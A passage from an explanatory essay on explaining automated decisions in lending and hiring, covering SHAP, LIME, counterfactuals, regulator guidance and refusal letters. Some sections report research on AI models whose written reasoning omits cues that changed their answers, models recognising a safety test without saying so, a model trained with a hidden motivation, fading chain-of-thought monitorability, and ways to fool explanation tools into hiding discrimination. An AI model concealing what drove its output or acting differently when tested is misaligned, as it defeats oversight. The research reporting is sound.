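The ICO doesn't say how much extra accuracy would justify a black box. Rudin's milder proposal would help by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The lender could fix a margin before running the comparison, for instance by considering a black box only if its AUC was at least 0.01 higher than an EBM's. A black box would not have met that test on any of the four credit datasets in the table.

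The ICO found that some banks and insurers train a black-box "challenger" model alongside the interpretable model that makes their decisions. The challenger serves as a benchmark and can help them choose better inputs. But if a loan officer sees the challenger's result while deciding on an application, the lender must be able to explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

### Attributing a refusal to its inputs

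By 2017, researchers were already applying forms of feature attribution and counterfactual explanation to loans. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, published that year, describes one technique that measures how much each variable contributed to a rejection and another that measures how close the applicant came to approval.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, one of the most widely used attribution methods, in 2016. To explain a decision about an applicant, LIME generates many slightly different versions of that applicant and scores them with the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, counting the versions most like the real applicant more heavily, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

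For the refused applicant, whose score is 0, LIME should estimate that an extra £1,000 of income adds about 1.25 percentage points to the probability of repayment. An extra year at the address adds about 5 points, and another missed payment subtracts about 22. These figures apply only if the invented applicants are very similar to the real one. The curve that converts scores to probabilities flattens at both ends, so the estimated effects shrink as the invented applicants differ more from the real one. The analyst chooses how much they can differ, and with a more irregular model this choice could turn a positive effect into a negative one.

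The main alternative uses Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among players who had cooperated, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference person's values. The second bracket is the change in the output when the analyst switches input i from the reference value to the applicant's. The first bracket is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S.

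The order matters because the effect of a change can depend on what has already changed. Suppose the reference person is an average applicant to this lender, who earns £45,000, has lived at the same address for five years and has missed 0.2 payments. The average applicant's score is 1.57, which gives a repayment probability of 0.83. If the analyst switches the missed payments first, the probability falls from 0.83 to 0.70, or 13 points, but if they are switched last, it falls from 0.67 to 0.50, or 17 points. Averaged over all six orders, missed payments account for 15 points, time at the address for 13 and income for 5. These add up to the 33-point gap between the average applicant and this one.

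The calculation is much easier for the score z, where the order doesn't matter. Each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference person's.

### The reference group can change the main reason

The lender could compare the applicant with the people it approved instead of with all applicants. On average, the approved applicants earn £60,000, have lived at the same address for six years and have missed 0.1 payments.

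| Input | Compared with average applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 × (40 − 45) = −0.25 | 0.05 × (40 − 60) = −1.00 |
| Years at address | 0.20 × (2 − 5) = −0.60 | 0.20 × (2 − 6) = −0.80 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.72 | −0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.81 |
| Total | −1.57 | −2.61 |

The missed payment is the main reason this applicant scored lower than the average applicant, while income is the main reason they scored lower than the average approved applicant. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and both sets of figures are correct, because each explains the score relative to a different group.

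The choice of comparison group also affects what the lender reveals. If its letters give only the top two reasons, they include the address rule when the applicant is compared with average applicants, but omit it by a margin of 0.01 when the comparison is with approved applicants. The second comparison would suit a lender that wanted to avoid disclosing the rule.

The law may not settle which applicants a refused applicant should be compared with. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests a comparison either with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, but requires neither. The comparison with people who just passed seems the most useful to someone who was refused, because the average for all approved applicants includes many who scored far above the pass mark.

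The reference group is a design choice, and the lender should disclose it. The lender should choose the group before seeing which reasons result, record why it chose that group, and use the same group for every applicant. It can then write in its letter, "Compared with customers whose applications we approved, your income lowered your score the most."

When inputs are correlated, changing one at a time can create unrealistic applicants. To avoid this, some versions of SHAP fill in the remaining inputs with values that tend to go with the ones already known. These versions can then assign a contribution to an input the model never uses, because it correlates with one the model does use, as in Rudin's race example. A lender that wants to explain what its model did should choose a version that changes only the values the model receives.

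### Finding a counterfactual

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Their method searches for an imaginary applicant, x′, who resembles the real applicant, x, as closely as possible but gets the desired result:

find the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f(x′) is the model's output for the imaginary applicant, y′ is the target output (0.80 for the lender) and d measures the distance between the two applicants. The first term penalises solutions that miss the target and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. This λ is unrelated to the one in Rudin's formula.

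Measuring the distance is the difficult part, because the software has to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. This fails for the lender's count of missed payments. If the average is 0.2 per applicant, at least 80% of applicants have missed none, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the software would have to divide by zero.

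The lender must therefore choose its own scale. Suppose it treats £10,000 of income, three years at an address and one missed payment as equally large changes. Removing the missed payment gives the greatest improvement for its size, but only raises the probability to 0.71, which is still a refusal. The smallest further change that would lead to approval is another 2.4 years at the address, so the lender's letter would be about staying there longer. If the lender had instead treated £15,000 of income as one unit, the smallest further change would have been raising income to £49,726, or about £49,800 with a small margin, and the letter would have been about earning more.

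Neither letter accounts for time. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but it will drop out of the calculation in twelve months. By then they will have lived at the address for three years. With no other changes, their score will be 1.1 and their probability 0.75, and they will need an income of about £45,800 instead of £49,800. If they miss no more payments and get no raise, they will qualify in about two and a half years, provided the lender still uses the same model.

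Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the change that the software calculates as smallest may not be the easiest for the person to make. Earning an extra £9,800 a year may be easy for someone about to finish an apprenticeship but impossible for someone who has retired. A designer can reduce this problem by offering several counterfactuals, leaving out changes that nobody could make, and stating the date by which each would apply. In 2020, Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan released DiCE, software that generates varied sets of counterfactuals. The lender should run every suggestion through the model before sending it, because an applicant who follows the advice and is still refused will have good reason to complain.

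### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

With the loan formula, an analyst can check a stated reason by redoing the sum. With a black box, the analyst has to test the reason indirectly. The ICO recommends making fidelity, its word for faithfulness, the main aim when choosing an explanation tool.

A deletion test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, replacing the top-ranked input should change the output more than replacing one chosen at random. For the refused applicant, replacing the missed payment with the average for all applicants raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. Replacing the years raises it to 0.65, and replacing the income raises it to 0.56. This order matches the ranking that uses average applicants as the reference group. But if the replacement values come from approved applicants,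 income has the largest effect, which supports the other ranking. A deletion test can therefore expose a bad method, but it doesn't show which reference group the lender should use.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by retraining image models after each deletion, and found that several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. In 2022 Yao Rong and colleagues found that the retraining test was also flawed, because the shape of the deleted area could reveal what was in the picture. A designer should use realistic replacement values, try more than one set of them, and always include a random ranking for comparison.

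Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. The classifiers no longer worked, so any faithful explanation should have changed completely. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced much the same picture, which mostly traced the edges of objects. Rudin gives an example in which the map of the image regions that led a network to identify a Siberian husky was almost identical to the map for a transverse flute.

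Passing the check proves less than failing it. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily get high scores, because noise also changes when the model does. The check is still worth running on tabular models, and it takes little work. The lender could shuffle the repayment records so that they no longer match the applicants, train a second model on the shuffled data and generate refusal letters from it. If the letters give the same reasons as before, the tool is not describing the model. If the tool passes, the lender should run the deletion test next.

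Different methods often produce different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on tabular, text and image data and found that the results often differed on which features mattered most, and sometimes on whether a feature counted for or against a result. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. Many had no principled way to resolve them and chose by personal preference or used the method they knew best.

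Later the same year, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju explained the disagreement by showing that eight common methods all approximate the model with a simpler one near the point of interest, but differ in how they define "near" and measure error. No method can be best for every definition of "near". In the loan example, LIME's slopes make a missed payment look far more important than £1,000 of income, while Shapley values calculated against approved applicants put income first, and both are accurate. A designer should decide what the explanation is for, then choose a method that suits that purpose and keep to it, because averaging several methods would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

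### Explanations that conceal bias

The tests above assume that nobody is trying to cheat. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how an organisation could hide a discriminatory model from LIME and SHAP. Both tools test the model on artificial people, whose data is often slightly unrealistic. A dishonest lender's software might detect, for example, that an applicant has missed 0.4 payments, which is impossible. It could then score that applicant with a harmless formula, while scoring real applicants by their ethnicity.

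Slack and colleagues built models of this kind from data on criminal justice and credit. One based its decisions only on race, but LIME usually ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important. SHAP was harder to manipulate, though it also failed in many cases. In 2021, Slack and other colleagues found that counterfactuals can also be manipulated. They trained models that appeared to make a better result equally easy for different groups to reach, but a tiny change to one group's data made it much easier for that group.

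A company can also make a sensitive feature look less important in SHAP results without changing the model. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues (2022) showed that it can do this by carefully selecting the people in the reference group used for comparison, and that an auditor who checks the sample with standard statistical tests may not notice.

Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023) developed defences that detect when a model treats artificial inputs differently and recover a more accurate explanation from it. More simply, auditors should draw the reference group themselves, inspect the model the lender actually uses, and test it on past applications and realistic variations of them. They should also compare refusal rates between groups directly, since those figures don't depend on any explanation tool.

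An explanation can conceal a problem without anyone intending to deceive. If a lender's model relies on postcodes, and postcodes closely follow ethnicity in the lender's area, an entirely faithful attribution will list "postcode" but not ethnicity. An interpretable model has the same limitation, but its readers can at least see that it uses postcode and ask why.

### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

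Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that some attribution methods can fail even when implemented correctly. Their theorems cover methods with two properties: the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output, and the contributions for a sum of two models equal the sums of the contributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks. For models flexible enough to take almost any shape, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, such as predicting whether a small increase in an input will raise or lower the output.

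An attribution of −0.25 for income means that the applicant's income gives a lower score than the average income would. In the loan formula, this also means that a slightly higher income would help, because the score rises in a straight line between £40,000 and £45,000. In a flexible model, the score could dip at £41,000 before rising again. The attribution would still be −0.25, but an applicant who took it as advice and earned another £1,000 would get a lower score.

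Eric Günther and colleagues extended this line of work in their 2025 paper *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the models that could have produced the decision. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and a counterfactual explanation is uninformative when the model could be any smooth function. Explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the model has a restricted form.

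These results don't rule out explaining a complex model, but they change how a designer should do it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant asks whether the missed payment led to the loan being refused, the lender should remove the missed payment from the input and run the model again, instead of inferring an answer from an attribution. For this applicant, the model still refuses the loan.

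A designer can also restrict the model in advance. Many lenders could require that the score never falls as income rises and never rises with missed payments, and publish these rules. This rules out the dip in the score at £41,000, so an applicant who hears that their income counted against them can be sure that earning more will not lower their score.

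## Explaining decisions made with language models

A lender can constrain its model so that a score never falls as income rises, because income enters the model as a single number. A job application, however, is several pages of prose, and an employer that wants software to read it will probably use a language model, a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. Because a language model can write, it can also produce reasons for its output.

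Suppose an employer receives 140 applications for a job as a payroll officer. For each one, a language model returns a score out of 100 and a short reason. Software ranks the applications by score, and the top 20 applicants get interviews. One applicant comes 31st with a score of 58 and the reason "Qualified and capable, but with less experience of supervising staff than the strongest candidates." Her employment history also has a year's gap, which the reason leaves out. The sentence about supervision could be true even if the gap was why she didn't get an interview.

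### Where the reasons come from

The simplest way to explain a score that a language model has given an application is to ask the model for its reason afterward. The model writes the reason by choosing words that plausibly follow the text so far, which includes the application and the score. Nothing in this process ensures that the reason describes how the model calculated the score. If an engineer changed a score of 58 to 85 before asking, the model would probably explain why the applicant was a strong candidate.

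Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more plausible as an explanation than one written after the score, because the model can use it when calculating the score. But the score can still depend on parts of the application that don't appear in the written reasoning. An employer also may not see all of the reasoning, since some providers give customers only a summary.

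Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while turning input into output. These are part of the calculation itself, but people can't read them directly, so a separate tool has to translate them into words.

### Testing reasons with a planted cue

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then ask again with a cue that favours a different answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the cue is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor:

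faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switches to the cued answer

If the cue changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%. The other 60 cases are left out because the cue made no visible difference. An employer could run a similar test by adding "Our finance director recommended this applicant" to some applications and checking whether the reasons given for any that rose in the ranking mention the recommendation.

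Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

Those models predated models trained specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested two of the newer kind, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of cue, including a suggested answer, an answer in the question's metadata and information that the model should not have had. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer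 on average than the faithful reasoning, so an employer shouldn't assume that a thorough-looking account is more reliable.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of cue. It was 53.9% for a suggested answer but only 35.5% for an appeal to consistency. An employer therefore can't rely on a result for another model or another kind of influence, and even the best model left out the cue about one time in ten.

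In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, the part an applicant would normally receive. The first figure probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, because a model can mention a cue and then dismiss it. The gap is still large, and an employer that forwards only the final answer is more likely to leave the applicant unaware of the cue. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which models can act on objectionable reasoning and then give an explanation that looks acceptable.

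Researchers disagree about how to score these tests. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggested answers, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes what the test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue. In the payroll case, the gap might lead the model to look closely at the applicant's dates and conclude that her experience was limited. Reasoning that mentioned only limited experience would then be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but it doesn't help the applicant much, because she would want to contest the gap.

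### Why written reasoning may become less informative

AI developers study models' written reasoning mainly to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions, though possibly fragile. A monitor can work with incomplete reasoning if it contains enough signs of misbehaviour. An explanation has to meet a higher standard because the applicant needs the reasons for one particular score.

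OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two warning signs, which were how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Later training that rewards good results can increase models' control over their written reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

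Scoring a job application probably requires much less step-by-step reasoning than solving a hard mathematics problem. A current model may do it without writing anything out, so the reasoning on the screen may have had little to do with the score. An engineer can check this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then asking the model to finish. If the score stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that text. Young reports that when Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried such changes on Claude models, the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks, so an employer would need to run the check on job applications.

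Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding neural networks completely. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, partly for a similar reason: models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warned, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

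Developers may be able to reverse some of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This training helped with three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in models they had not altered. But reasoning can predict an output without giving its cause. If a model writes "She lacks supervisory experience, so I will score her low", a reader can predict the low score even if the model gave it because of the gap.

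### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method for turning a language model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a description must contain information about the activation if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it.

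Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The researchers' trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not measure whether a description is true or even readable, so they had to check the descriptions in other ways.

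In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence, beyond the description's plausibility, that it had picked out something that affected the output.

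The descriptions can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model had recognised the test, although its reasoning never mentioned this. In another experiment, the company trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked automated auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

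The tool also invents details. Given a passage about a dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long document.

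For a rejected applicant, the most relevant finding may be that the descriptions can include a person's gender or occupation when a model could infer these from the text. If a description of the payroll application mentioned a woman returning from maternity leave, the employer would have good reason to investigate, but would not know whether that information had changed the score. An employer shouldn't quote such a description in a rejection letter. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

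### Letting a visible rule decide

Since no source of reasons is dependable enough alone, a designer can reduce how much of the decision needs explaining. The employer first fixes its criteria, before anyone reads an application. It might choose these:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Has a payroll qualification | 3 |
| Each full year of payroll work, up to five | 1 |
| Has supervised staff | 2 |

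An employer might score job applicants against a table of standards and interview anyone with six points or more. A dated copy of the table shows which standards the employer chose and that they were not invented to suit a candidate, but it does not show that a language model applied them. If the employer pasted the table into the model's instructions and asked for an overall score, the model could still favour applicants from a famous university.

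The employer can prevent this by asking the model only to extract facts and using ordinary software to add up the points. The applicant has a qualification and two full years of payroll work, and the model records no supervisory experience. Her total is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, one point short. If she had spent the missing year in payroll work, she would have had six points and an interview. The employer now knows that the gap kept her from getting an interview, and will have to defend or change the rule if she spent that year on maternity leave.

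Young describes a research version of this approach, by Qing Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. The step from code to answer is faithful by construction, but the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be written as code. An employer judging the quality of a covering letter has the same difficulty. It could break the judgement into smaller questions, which Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues found makes a model's reasoning more faithful, or it could leave the judgement to a recruiter.

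The extraction step still needs checking. The employer can require the model to quote the passage behind each answer and use software to confirm that the passage appears in the application. This catches invented quotations but doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, or that the model extracted everything relevant. The applicant had also written that she "looked after two trainees". If that counts as supervision, her total should be seven. Sending her the extracted facts and quotations would let her point this out, which would be hard to do if she received only a general comment about the strongest candidates.

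### Changing one detail at a time

An employer can test whether the gap affects the result without relying on the model's reasons. It copies the application, makes the previous job last a year longer, changes nothing else and runs both versions. As the previous section advised for scoring models, the employer reruns the model instead of inferring an answer from an attribution. But a language model often chooses its words partly at random, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

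Suppose the employer is still using the original system of scores out of 100. It runs each version 50 times against the same 139 other applications. The version with the gap reaches the top 20 in 18 runs (36%), and the version without it does so in 33 (66%). The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference, is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 50) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 points

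A difference of more than three standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the employer can conclude that changing the dates made this applicant more likely to get an interview. It can't conclude that the model penalises gaps in general, or that the model treated her gap as a sign of motherhood, because the altered version also gives her an extra year of experience. A third version that keeps the gap but adds a year of experience earlier in her career would help to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the experience.

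*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) extends this idea to whole sets of applications. It tests models that decide on job interviews, loans and university places, and looks for details that change decisions but do not appear in the written reasoning. The statistical method, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If removing the gap turned 24 rejections into interviews and 6 interviews into rejections, the test statistic would be

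(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

If the gap had no effect, a result this large would occur about once in a thousand tests. An employer that tests many details will eventually find one that seems to matter only by chance, so the study uses a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter. For 20 details, the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by 20 to give 0.0025, and this result, at about 0.001, still passes.

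The test can reveal an influence that nobody thought to ask the model about, but it does not show whether the influence is legitimate. Dropping the payroll qualification, for example, should change decisions. The test also misses the effects of details that the employer never varied, and of details that matter only in combination.

These results apply only to the system the employer tested. The employer should therefore log the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings, the application as the model received it and every output, including any written reasoning. Without this log, nobody can tell whether the same system assessed applicants in March and June, because the provider may have updated the model in between. The log doesn't explain the outputs, however, and the employer may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the provider has withdrawn that version.

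### Whether a checkable justification is enough

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should focus less on how an algorithm decided and more on the question "Why does this make sense?" They propose using language models to answer that question for professionals, in terms the professionals already use. For example, a nurse might hear why a change of dose suits a patient, instead of seeing that kidney function contributed +0.15. The proposal draws partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts.

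A defender of the payroll employer could extend this argument to applicants. Human recruiters cannot observe their own brains, and they too may be wrong about what influenced them. People judge a recruiter's reasons by whether they are true, relevant and consistent with the job description. The applicant can check a statement about her supervisory experience against her application, but she cannot use a list of activations. If the reason is enough to reject her under published criteria, it arguably doesn't matter what else affected the model.

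The opposing view is that she can check whether she has supervised staff, but not whether that was why she came 31st. If 12 of the 20 people invited to interview had no supervisory experience either, the reason would be true of her but would not explain the result. A biased system could find a true weakness in every application it rejected. The Court of Justice's "actually applied" test also seems to exclude such reasons for solely automated decisions with significant effects. Meske and colleagues themselves leave open how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect one informs a serious decision.

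Their proposal suits the nurse better than the applicant. A nurse who receives a medical argument for a dose can weigh it against what she knows about the patient and reject it. The applicant receives her reason after the employer has acted. A justification is enough for her only if the employer decides by it, applying the stated criteria to all 140 applications and interviewing everyone who meets them. The stated reason is then the real reason, and any remaining doubt is about the facts the model extracted, which she can correct.

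## Telling people that AI is used and why it decided as it did

A lender that knows the real reasons for a refusal must still explain them to the applicant. Under the British principle "be transparent", it gives notice before the decision, explains the decision when announcing it, and supplies more detail to anyone who asks. According to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and reported in March 2026 that many did not give candidates transparent information. Employers were also inconsistent about letting candidates challenge a decision.

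### Notice before the decision

The ICO's *Task 6*, the chapter on presenting explanations in the British guidance, recommends giving people process-based explanations before any decision. An organisation can also say in advance who will be responsible for the decision, what data it will use and how the result could affect the person. It can usually give the reasons for a particular result only afterwards, though some lenders could let people try out the model first. The refused applicant could have entered £40,000, two years and one missed payment into a calculator on the lender's website and learned the likely answer without applying.

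The invented lender could put this notice at the top of its form:

> A computer model will decide whether we approve this application. It uses your income, your time at your current address and any payments you missed in the past 12 months. We get your payment record from a credit agency. If we refuse your application, we will tell you why, and you can ask a person to look at it again.

Few applicants would see this in a privacy policy. The ICO wants organisations to put such information on the page where they collect people's data, or behind a prominent link there. Its draft guidance of March 2026 describes an online retailer that offers some customers credit. The retailer gives a short summary at sign-up, with a link to the details. When customers are making a purchase, it also shows them "just-in-time" notices explaining how it will use information about that purchase.

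### What people want from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil.

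His example is a system that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a bee instead of a fly, a good answer mentions the stinger and the four wings. The bee's six legs are irrelevant because a fly also has six, but they would be the obvious answer if the user had expected a spider. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between two cases, not every cause.

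A refused applicant may have more than one comparison in mind. Compared with the average approved customer, the applicant's income lowered their score the most. But the applicant may instead ask why the lender approved a colleague who also earns £40,000, has lived at one address for five years and has missed no payments. The colleague's score is 1.5. Time at the address accounts for 0.6 of the difference between their scores, the applicant's missed payment accounts for 0.9, and income accounts for none. The lender therefore has to say which comparison it is making, or the applicant may mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

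Miller also found that people rarely want every cause of an event and are used to picking out one or two. Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do, so a refusal letter should lead with the reasons and leave the figure of 0.50 for those who want it. A statistical pattern is also unsatisfying unless its cause is explained. Most tenants told that "people who have moved recently repay less often" would ask why.

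Giving only some of the factors makes an explanation easier to use, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision may need the ones left out. Miller himself describes the way people select causes as biased. Choosing the factors with the largest effects only partly solves this, because a factor's relevance also depends on the recipient's interests and expectations, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out. A lender with 200 inputs should therefore give the few that mattered most, plus any smaller ones that applicants are likely to dispute or be able to correct. A lender with only three inputs has no good reason to leave any out.

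### Layers and wording

The ICO recommends layering explanations to avoid overloading people. The organisation puts its priority explanations in the first layer, such as a letter, and the rest in a second or third, such as linked pages or expanding sections. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* advises making every relevant explanation available to the people affected, so layering should change only the order in which people see them. A lender could still misuse layering by putting the address rule three clicks away.

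The top layer should also lead to a conversation. The ICO wants people to be able to discuss and clarify an explanation with a competent person, even if they don't want to contest anything. This fits Miller's finding that explanation is social, since people adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes. Someone explaining a decision by phone can adapt in this way, which isn't possible in a letter.

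In its 2026 draft, the ICO tells organisations to use clear and plain language and to describe what information they use, why it is relevant, how they process it and what effect it may have. A table of scores such as "income −1.00, missed payments −0.81" would not be enough. Meske and colleagues cite research in which such scores were accurate but did not give non-experts the kind of understanding they wanted. Some people will need large print or an explanation by phone, and the Equality Act 2010 may require the organisation to provide these.

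Organisations should also consider any imbalance of power. An applicant who badly needs credit may worry that a complaint will annoy the lender, so the letter should state that asking for a review will not count against them.

Children need explanations suited to their stage of development, perhaps with pictures or interactive features, and the organisation should check that children can understand them. A games company whose software suspends a ten-year-old's account might write: "We paused your account because our computer marked your message to Sam as unkind. If you think this is a mistake, press the green button and a person will read your message."

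### The refusal letter, written badly and well

Many people will recognise this kind of letter:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we cannot offer you a loan. The factors we take into account may include your income, length of residence, payment history and other information available to us. You are welcome to apply again.

The lender could write this instead:

> We have refused your application for a loan. A computer model made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The model used only three facts about you: your income of £40,000 a year and your two years at your current address, both from your application form, and one missed payment in the past 12 months, from a credit agency. It did not consider why you missed the payment. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and we will score your application again. Compared with customers whose applications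 we approved, your income lowered your score the most, and the missed payment and your time at your address each lowered it somewhat less. We would still have refused you without the missed payment. With no missed payment and an income of about £49,800, we would have approved the loan. In a year's time this missed payment will no longer count. If you have missed no others and still live at the same address, you will then need an income of about £45,800, provided we are using the same model. You can send us more information, ask for a person to review the decision, or challenge it, including our use of any of these facts, by contacting the lending review team on the number above. The team can change the decision and will reply within ten working days. Asking for a review will not affect any future application. We compare refusal rates for men and women every three months. You can find the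 results, how accurate the model is and why we count time at an address on our website, or ask the team for a printed copy.

In the bad letter, "careful consideration" suggests that a person read the application. An applicant who believes this has no reason to ask for human review. The second sentence of the good letter corrects this impression.

The phrase "may include" makes the bad letter true of every applicant, so no applicant can learn from it why they got their own result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the result, so the good letter gives a source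 for each fact.

Giving people the actual values behind a decision lets them catch mistakes that they couldn't catch from a label such as "payment history". In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge imaginary credit decisions. In one of them, the algorithm's data wrongly showed a debt collection account. More than 90% of participants challenged that decision, whichever of four explanations they received.

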